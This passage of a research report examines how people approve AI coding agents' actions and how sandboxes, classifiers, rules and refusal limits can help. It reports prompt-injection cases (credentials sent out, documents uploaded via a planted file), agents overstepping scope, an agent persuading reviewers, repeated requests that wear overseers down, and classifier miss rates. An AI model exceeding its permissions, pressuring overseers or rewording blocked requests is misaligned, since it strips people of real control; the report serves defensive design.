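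| Why the overseer approved | When a refused request returns | In a second look with nothing at stake | When asked to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes danger is rare | Usually refuses again | Approves again | Cites the agent's record |
| Habituation | May not notice that it is the same request | Refuses, if the review makes them read it | Can't describe the request |
| Exhaustion | Approves more often late in the day | Refuses after rest, less often before | Describes part of it |
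| Giving in | Approves after a few rounds | Refuses, even without rest | Describes a doubt, if honest |

These are predictions, and people will often fit more than one row. The hardest case to identify is an overseer who stopped reading because refusing was pointless, since they would look habituated on every measure in the table. To tell the two apart, the organisation would have to make refusing easier for several weeks and see whether the overseer caught more of the seeded test requests.

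## Asking people less often

If overseers approve carelessly because agents ask too often, the obvious remedy is for agents to ask less often. Designers can put harmful actions out of the agent's reach, let the overseer decide in advance or for a whole task at once, or have a second AI model review each action. All of these spare the overseer harmless requests, but they differ in how they handle dangerous ones, which a person may no longer see.

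### Confining the agent

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet servers. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go beyond these limits. Both limits are necessary because an agent with an unrestricted internet connection could send the user's passwords to a stranger, and an agent that could change any file could get around the limit on its connection.

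The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. OpenAI's Codex also has a sandbox. In a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, and only the other 720 would have interrupted someone, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

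Unlike a human overseer, a sandbox works as well at the end of the day as at the start, and it still works when someone has fooled the user. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to run a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably have stopped it, because the instruction came from the user.

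But a sandbox does not block harmful actions that stay within its limits. It would not stop `python3 setup.py` from overwriting a configuration file in the developer's own project. Attackers can also misuse a permitted connection. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork needs a connection to Anthropic's servers to run.

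The remaining prompts appear when the agent tries to leave the sandbox, and a tired user may approve one without reading it. The first version of Cowork avoided this by running in a sealed virtual machine with no component that could grant an exception, so users could not approve legitimate exceptions either.

### Rules set in advance

Yan tested standing rules in August 2026 on 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach (actions beyond what the person had asked for). For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

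The participants used one of three permission designs:

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- In the second, a model let eight necessary actions through and asked 44 people about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fitted none of these and went ahead automatically.

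| | Judged every action | Model reviewed first | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked, by people or rules | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt asked about it | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by setting rules could also be due to chance.

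Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was too small. These later recruits made up 19 of the group's 35 members and may have differed from the rest. They do not explain the result, because the gaps were larger among the 94 people from the random stage, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5). But these estimates are less precise, since only 16 of the 94 had set rules.

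The rules had little effect because most of them still left each request for the person to decide. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of 35 chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked only overreach there, but they could not have known that when they chose. Their "ask" rules then produced 199 prompts about overreach, and they approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

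The loss of protection came almost entirely from these answers. The "never" rules had already blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreach actions. If people had then refused the 199 prompts as often as the first group did, the total blocked would have been about 150 (61%), slightly better than judging everything, but they actually blocked 97.

It is unclear why they approved so much more. The strictest people may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. This can only be part of the explanation, because 31 of the 35 saw a request to post publicly that the user was travelling, and 15 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 43% of the group would have approved, compared with 21% of the people who judged every action. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions.

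Some of these approvals were probably sincere. The money was imaginary, and 88% of the first group approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which also counted as overreach. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to reveal much about fatigue. The experiment is better evidence that people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions would prompt them later, and offering narrower rules, such as one for a single recipient.

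The software also has to apply the rules correctly. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to a category beforehand. A prototype that used a language model to sort real tools let through 14% of those that a "never" rule should have blocked.

Software can also predict people's answers, so that they don't have to write rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in imagined situations. Their model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, and its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time. Those participants had nothing to gain by clicking yes, but a model trained on approvals from real work would also learn from the careless ones that Salerno and colleagues describe.

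### One decision for many steps

An overseer can approve a plan for the whole task instead of each command. Devin, a coding agent, asks once about its plan and again when its code is ready for review, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, reviewing plans may be a better use of their attention.

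But a plan leaves out details, so the developer might approve a step called "install the project in the new environment" without learning that it overwrites a configuration file. A careless approval of a plan also covers more than a careless approval of a single action. Anthropic's documentation lists "Yes, and use auto mode" as the usual first option when Claude Code presents a plan. Choosing it accepts the plan and hands most later decisions to a second model. Users can instead accept the plan and keep reviewing each edit. They can also accept a plan by accident, because the key combination that normally switches modes approves the plan when the question is on the screen.

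Overseers can also check the work at a few points along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from there. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise expected total time, given how often steps fail and how long checking and redoing take.

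A rough version of the calculation shows what this implies. Suppose the overseer checks every n steps. Each check takes c seconds, each step fails with probability q, and redoing a step takes t seconds. A mistake halfway between checks means redoing about n/2 steps, so the time lost per step is roughly

c/n + q × t × n/2

which is smallest when n = √(2c / (q × t)). The table uses invented values of 10 seconds for c and 20 for t.

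| Chance that a step fails | Steps between checks | Chance that a check finds a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 3% |

An agent that makes a hundredth as many mistakes still needs about a tenth as many checks, and nearly all of them find nothing. People tend to overlook problems they rarely see, so even well-placed checkpoints may lose their effect as agents improve.

Zhou and colleagues tested their own model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents at shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle,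 but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The experiment compared checkpoints with a single late check and measured time instead of harm, so it shows that a few checks can be worth the interruption, but not that they are as safe as a prompt for every step. Six of each person's seven tasks also contained a mistake, which would keep people alert. A schedule based only on time could omit the check before an irreversible step, so Zhou and colleagues suggest considering compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

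### How Claude Code's automated review decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier takes over most of the overseer's decisions. Newer versions start in this mode on every plan unless a setting or an organisation's configuration changes it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles most actions in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, but sets aside any that would allow almost anything, such as a rule permitting every Python command.
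2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way.

According to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, in which the model reasons about them before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages.

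In that design the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, as GPT-4 tried to persuade the consultants. Removing the output keeps out hostile text from files and web pages. But the classifier, much like the developer, might see `python3 setup.py` without seeing what is in an existing script. If the developer had told the agent to leave the configuration file alone, the classifier should block any action it recognises as breaking that instruction. That protection can disappear if Claude Code later shortens the conversation to save space, so the documentation recommends a fixed rule where the user needs a guarantee.

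Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says in the conversation. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. For many other blocked actions, such as overwriting shared code history, the user can give permission by naming the exact action and target. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't name the branch.

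After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. This stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through. But the developer now has to answer an agent that has already been blocked several times. Approving the request switches auto mode back on, so a developer who wants the work to continue without interruption has a reason to give in. Anthropic's accounts include no figures on how people answer these prompts.

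Codex has a similar reviewer, which handles only requests to act outside the sandbox and never sees what the agent does inside it. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. The agent found another way in four of the seven refused cases, so only three reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped, but they warn that people testing it could still mislead it.

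### How well the automated review works

Anthropic also used its model-graded review of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 to compare manual approval with auto mode. The model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. By those scores, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

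The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half. The overall result depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it examined or what share of each kind the systems had flagged.

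Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more can go wrong in them, and only random assignment could rule this out. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model can also misjudge how serious an action was and whether the user wanted it.

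The attack tests avoid the problem of who chooses which mode, because the testers know which actions are attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that got through, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get through.

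Auto mode seems to have more trouble with ambiguous instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that exceeded that scope, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so this rate would not apply to ordinary work either.

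Anthropic found a similar weakness when it examined the classifier's misses. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for instance because they had approved a similar action earlier. An approval given out of fatigue can therefore lead the classifier, which is meant to compensate for such approvals, to allow a dangerous action later.

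### Saved attention or a missing check

Supporters of fewer prompts argue that people will look harder at those that remain. Yan's second group offers a small test of this. The model removed eight harmless requests and left all seven cases of overreach, so 70% of the prompts this group saw should have been refused, compared with 39% for those who judged everything. The second group still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who would otherwise face hundreds.

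The trial in Dutch intensive care units is more encouraging, since patients received fewer dangerous drug combinations when the software gave only high-risk warnings. Vorwerck's interviews also suggest that some people save their attention for what matters. Besides the engineer at Gusto, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and they were describing their own habits.

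People might instead spend the saved time reviewing the finished work, but they can get careless there too. Yu and colleagues found that, among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points with experience, whether the code came from Codex, Copilot or Devin. Such similar rises suggest a change in the reviewers more than an improvement in one agent, although all three could have improved together.

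Critics reply that taking people out removes a check and makes the classifier's mistakes hard to see. How much that check protects depends on the person. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%, so most of them would be safer with the classifier. Someone who reliably catches more than 89% would be less safe with it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

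The worry about hidden mistakes has more support. Claude Code lists the actions that the classifier has blocked, so users can notice and overrule false alarms, but the list doesn't include dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions contained a block, and that an engineer there found the blocks sensible. This is evidence about false alarms, but not about how many dangerous actions went through. To find that out, a company would have to plant test requests or have someone examine a sample of the allowed actions.

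Willison wants to limit what agents can reach instead of relying on a classifier. His example is a software package with instructions for the agent to download a second package before running its tests. The second package steals the user's data. The command looks like normal setup work, and he doubts any version of auto mode could recognise the attack. A sandbox with no access to valuable data would limit the damage even if both the classifier and the overseer approved the command.

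## Making refusal easy and final

Sandboxes, rules and automated reviewers reduce the number of requests, but some still reach a person. That person is more likely to give in when refusing takes a long time, when refused requests keep coming back, or when work stops until they say yes. Designers can change all of these conditions. They can also make approval take more thought, or let the person leave a request unapproved.

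Most of the evidence for these designs comes from outside AI. Where the table lists another field, any claim about AI agents is an inference.

| Design | What it changes for the overseer | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on asking again | Refused requests return less often | Phone permissions and EU consent rules |
| Quiet requests | Ignoring a request is enough to refuse it | Web browsers |
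| Number matching | Approving takes a deliberate act | Login security |
| Prompts that state consequences | Reasons to refuse are easier to see | AI agents: 80 volunteers judged their requests |
| Automatic refusal | Refusing takes no effort | AI agents: simulated tasks |
| Deferral, handover and a second approver | One tired person no longer has to decide alone and at once | Consent banners, sleep research and visual search |
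| Limits on pressure and full records | Requests are less forceful, and others can see what happened | Police interrogation |

### Two refusals on Android

An Android app that wants to use the camera or the phone's location has to ask through a dialog that the operating system controls. Since Android 11, if a user taps "Deny" more than once for the same permission, Android treats the refusal as permanent and stops showing the dialog for as long as the app stays installed, according to the Android Developers guide *Request runtime permissions*. Earlier versions showed the dialog every time the app asked, unless the user had chosen "don't ask again". According to the guide, the change discourages repeated requests.

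The limit gives app makers a reason to ask sparingly, since an app that asks too early may lose the chance to ask again. The guide gives no figures on whether users now approve fewer things they don't want.

A similar limit would help the overseer in the earlier illustration, for whom each refusal took 2 minutes and the risk of approving felt like a loss of 6. If a refused request returns with probability r, but the agent may make it at most m times, holding out takes an average of

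t(1 − rᵐ) / (1 − r)

minutes, where t is the time each refusal takes.

| Most times the agent may ask | Time to hold out if 80% of refused requests return | Time to hold out if 95% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 2 | 3.6 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 3 | 4.9 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| 4 | 5.9 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 5 | 6.7 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| No limit | 10.0 minutes | 40.0 minutes |

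This overseer refuses whenever holding out takes less than 6 minutes. With no limit, they give in at both of the two rates at which the request returns, but with a limit of three they refuse at both. Each refusal under a limit also brings the end of the exchange closer, whereas without one the overseer expects as much trouble after the tenth refusal as after the first.

A permanent refusal is inconvenient for people who tapped the wrong button or changed their minds. In *Runtime Permission once rejected*, a thread on a developers' forum, Arf asked whether to tell users to reinstall an app so that it could request the permission again. Another member replied that most apps first explain the request on their own screen, and open the official dialog only if the user seems willing. A "no" on the app's own screen does not count towards Android's limit.

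Google's guide for app makers recommends a screen explaining a permission request when the reason for it is unclear, but says the screen must offer a way to decline. It adds that "persistent nagging to reconsider is not respectful" of a user's choice. An app could use this screen to get round a limit on permission prompts, and an AI agent could do the same by first asking in ordinary conversation whether to run a setup script. The limit would have to cover those questions too.

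### Requests that people can ignore

Google's Chrome browser makes it almost effortless to refuse many of the requests websites make to send notifications. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *"Shhh...be Quiet!"*, found that these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts, and that users granted only 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android. Chrome now shows many of them as a small label in the address bar, so a user can in effect refuse by doing nothing.

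Chrome at first quietened requests from websites whose requests users nearly always refused, and from all websites for anyone who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 40 million users. The rate at which people actively denied requests fell by 22.5% on desktop and 30.0% on Android, while the rate at which they granted them fell by only 3.7% and 5.0%.

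Chrome later replaced the three-refusals rule with a model that predicts whether someone will grant a request. Users granted only about 1% of the requests it quieted, but that figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because people can't grant a request they haven't seen. In the researchers' survey of 13,109 Chrome users, 51% had not noticed the quiet label. A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to let the website do what it wanted. Only 40% picked a useful first step for allowing it.

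Most respondents still liked the idea, and 84% of those asked found it at least moderately helpful. Among people who felt uneasy and explained why, the most common complaint was a lack of control. Only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

A website usually works without notifications, but an agent may be unable to finish its task without the action it requested. Quiet requests would therefore suit optional actions, such as deleting temporary files. A tool could also borrow Chrome's earlier rule and, after three refusals in a row, put the agent's further requests in a list for the overseer to read later. Claude Code's auto mode does nearly the opposite, and resumes prompting after its classifier blocks three actions in a row.

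### European rules on asking again

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with repeated requests only indirectly. Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation*, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. It mentions repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made, but only as a practice on which the Commission may issue guidelines. It also excludes practices covered by the General Data Protection Regulation, so it probably does not apply to most cookie banners. Nor would it normally apply to a coding agent, because the Act defines online platforms as services that spread their users' content to the public.

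The Digital Markets Act sets a firmer limit for "gatekeepers", the largest technology platforms. Under Article 5(2), if someone refuses or withdraws consent to certain uses of personal data across services, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once in a year (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). Draft guidelines from October 2025 would also rule out slightly altered requests, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*.

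In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for consent requests generally. After a refusal, an organisation would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. *Digital Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the idea as convincing but raises the question of how courts and regulators will interpret "the same purpose". Business groups objected to the waiting period and asked lawmakers to revise it in a joint statement published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026).

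The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. They want to shorten the wait to four months, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Cornelißen expects one in February 2027, citing the news site netzpolitik.org in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

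The member states also removed a requirement for websites to obey consent signals sent by browsers. The requirement would have let people refuse once in their browser settings instead of on every website.

### When is it the same request?

None of these rules was written for an agent that needs approval to run a command, and a wait of several months would make little sense for one. An agent's situation can change within the hour, unlike a website's request, which stays much the same. The developer who refused `python3 setup.py` because of a release at five may have no objection at six. A refusal could instead last until the task ends or the reason for it disappears.

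Repeated requests are also harder to recognize when they come from an agent than when they come from an Android app. Android counts refusals against a fixed list of permissions, but an agent can reach the same result through many different commands. A tool that compared only the wording would treat `pip install .` as new, even though it may run the script that the developer has just refused. The tool should therefore compare what the commands would do.

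The overseer could also say how far a refusal extends, as Salerno and colleagues suggest when they distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting a whole approach. To ask again, an agent would then have to show the earlier refusal and say what had changed. This should still allow a real improvement, such as running the script on a copy of the project.

None of the studies described here tested such a rule. If the software matched requests too broadly, one refusal could block harmless work, and overseers might hesitate to refuse at all. If it matched them too narrowly, the agent could keep rewording the request.

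### Making approval deliberate

Number matching defends against thieves who send repeated sign-in notifications to wear people down. The login screen shows a number, which the account holder has to enter in an app on their phone to approve the sign-in. If a thief started the sign-in, the number is on the thief's screen, where the account holder can't see it. The account holder can still refuse with one tap, but can't approve by reflex.

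In the earlier example, someone had a 1% chance of approving any one notification by mistake, and so a 63% chance of approving at least one out of 100. If they also had to guess a two-digit number, those chances would fall to about 0.01% and 1%. A thief can get round this by phoning the account holder, pretending to be from the company's support desk and reading out the number.

Number matching would do less for an agent's requests. The prompt and the number would both appear on the developer's own screen, so copying the number would prove only that the developer had read it. Having them type something that matters to the decision, such as the name of the file the agent will overwrite, would be more useful. Even that can become a habit if people have to do it forty times in an afternoon.

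Making approval take more effort also does little to stop people giving in. If 80% of refused requests come back, with no limit on how often, approving would have to take the overseer in the illustration more than 4 extra minutes before refusing became easier. A few seconds of typing could prevent a reflexive approval, but wouldn't change the mind of someone who expects the request to keep coming back.

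Extra steps could drive people to switch prompts off, as many users of coding agents already do, so designers could limit them to actions that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be reversed, and that the tool should ask for additional confirmation for actions that can't be reversed.

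### Prompts that state consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the overseer what an action would lead to. They call it the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and it follows four principles:

- It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so that nobody has to remember it.
- It names the exact tool, file and recipient, and the approval covers only those details.
- It describes the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
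- It links each claim to the recorded events behind it and says where evidence is missing.

In the earlier example, an agent may send an auditor only summary totals. The overseer now reads in the new prompt that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would give the auditor that file. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the overseer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. Separate software records what the agent did, so the agent can't improve its case by describing the action favourably.

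Volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with this prompt as with a short description, but most of that improvement came from showing them the relevant facts. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the new prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than a full log of the same facts, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Arranging the facts this way did not help when the danger depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The researchers suggest a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

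For the developer, such a prompt might say that the setup script will replace a configuration file they edited at 3:40 and that there is no backup. They would then not have to investigate the command or work out how to explain a refusal. The prompt might also make the later harm feel more real. In the illustration, the overseer gave later harm 30% of its full weight. If refused requests came back 80% of the time, the overseer would refuse only if that weight rose above 50%. The experiment cannot show whether a better prompt has this effect, because refusing had no downside for the volunteers and no refused request came back.

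These prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the experiment, forty decisions would take about 22 minutes with the new prompt and 11 with the short description. If only four of the forty used the new prompt, the total would be about 12 minutes. Hossain and colleagues also warn that overseers may trust a confident summary that is wrong, and recommend testing whether people notice deliberate mistakes.

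### Refusing by default

In the same paper, researchers tested what happens when software refuses requests without asking anyone. They ran two agents, built on small open models, through simulated office tasks, some of which included hostile text meant to make the agent break the user's restriction. In one setting the system approved every request, and in the other it blocked any request that would break the restriction or that it lacked the evidence to judge.

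| | Every request approved | Bad and unclear requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: attacked tasks that ended in harm | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Second agent: attacked tasks that ended in harm | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| First agent: ordinary tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Second agent: ordinary tasks completed | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

Default refusal therefore prevented most of the harm and stopped a few useful tasks. When the software's record of events had gaps, the system blocked more requests because it couldn't judge them, and completion of ordinary tasks fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unclear cases to a person with a statement of what is missing.

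Time-outs raise the same problem, since the tool has to refuse, approve or wait when a prompt goes unanswered. Approving would let an agent act just because its overseer was away. In the illustration, approval loses 20 minutes on average, so refusing by default is better as long as refusing a harmless request wastes less than about 20 minutes. Many actions are much less risky, and refusing those could waste more time than it saves.

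A refusal also does less damage if the agent carries on with the rest of its work. In its guide, Google tells app makers to keep as much of an app working as possible after a refusal and to say exactly which feature is missing. An agent could likewise finish the rest of the migration and report that it had not run the setup script, so the developer wouldn't have to choose between approving the script and stopping everything.

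### Deciding later, or letting someone else decide

A "decide later" button would let an overseer clear the screen without approving the request or having to explain a refusal on the spot. When cookie banners had an X in the corner, about a fifth of people clicked it, even though the banners also offered "accept all" and "reject all". This suggests that some people want to dismiss a prompt without answering it.

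Deferred requests can pile up, and a tired person may approve them all at once at the end of the day. A tool could prevent this by automatically refusing them after a set time and by not offering an "approve all" button. Deferral would also be little help to a developer whose five o'clock release can't go ahead without the script.

Handing the request to a rested colleague deals with tiredness directly. In the sleep experiment, rested students were much less likely than sleep-deprived ones to sign the false statement when first asked. A colleague without the same deadline would also be under less pressure. But the colleague might not know which files matter or what the developer intended, and the developer might approve a request to avoid bothering them. The handover would have to take one click and include the facts needed to decide.

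For a few dangerous actions, an organisation could require two people to approve. Someone who gives in could then not approve the action alone, but the second person may rely on the first. The table shows the share of dangerous requests that a pair would stop if either person could refuse. It uses the 70% detection rate from the visual search research and the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment.

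| Share that each person stops alone | Pair decides independently | Second person copies the first half the time | Second person always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 81% | 70% |
| 13.6% | 25% | 19% | 13.6% |

Adding a second approver can help a lot when both people are attentive, but two careless people would still approve about three-quarters of dangerous requests. It is also hard to make their judgments independent. Two people who see the same uninformative prompt will tend to miss the same things, and searching in pairs was one of the remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Hiding the first person's answer from the second would remove the simplest reason to copy, but the second might still relax because someone else is checking.

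### What police reform suggests

Kassin and colleagues propose seven reforms to prevent false confessions, and most have a plausible counterpart for agents. The counterparts in the right-hand column are inferences, since the reforms concern people in police custody.

| Reform for police | Counterpart for an AI agent's requests |
|---|---|
| Record every interview in full from a neutral camera angle | Log every request, refusal and argument as well as the final approval |
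| Require evidence of guilt before starting an interrogation | Let the agent ask only after it has shown that the task needs the action |
| Limit the length of detention and interrogation | Limit how often an agent may ask and how long one person answers |
| Ban false evidence and hints of leniency | Ban invented deadlines and unsupported reassurance |
| Require a lawyer for young and vulnerable suspects | Let the overseer consult someone with no stake in the result |
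| Keep witnesses and forensic examiners from hearing about the confession | Hide the first decision from a second reviewer |
| Stop penalising innocent people who confessed when they seek compensation | Don't punish overseers for reporting that they gave in |

The remaining reform would replace accusatory questioning with research-based interview methods. An agent could similarly ask an open question, such as how the developer wants to handle the configuration file, instead of asking the developer to approve one command.

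About 30 American states now require police to record at least some interrogations. A recording lets others see how the suspect came to confess, though it doesn't make it easier to hold out at the time. An agent's log that contains only the final approval is like a recording that starts with the confession. A full log would show that the developer had refused three times and that the agent had answered each refusal with a new argument. Managers could then fix the cause, and investigators could judge the developer more fairly.

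In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records or audit logs of what an agent had done. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Software would therefore have to pick out the important patterns in the logs, such as an approval that follows several refusals.

Limits on how long an agent can keep asking could also backfire. An agent that may ask only ten times in an afternoon might put twenty actions into one request, and a careless approval would cover all of them. A ban on pressure must still allow honest warnings, because an overseer needs to know if a refusal will delay the release. The agent should be able to cite evidence for any such warning, as the prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues do.

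### Rules for the AI itself

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists a denied permission among the obstacles Claude will meet during long tasks. It tells Claude to be wary of reasoning that conveniently lets it finish, and especially of deciding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. If Claude can't complete the task within those limits, it may report that. The constitution also tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation.

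These rules cover pleading and deceptive rewording fairly well, but help less with an agent that honestly believes a second request is justified, asks politely, and asks again ten minutes later. Each request might be reasonable on its own, but together they would wear the overseer down. A more specific rule could borrow from Android and treat a second refusal as final unless the overseer raises the matter again.

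Guidelines also depend on the model following them. Android doesn't rely on app makers to stop asking, because the operating system controls the dialog and counts the refusals. An agent tool could enforce a similar limit on requests that its software recognises as repeats. When the software misses a repeat, the overseer would still depend on the model to treat the earlier refusal as covering the new request.
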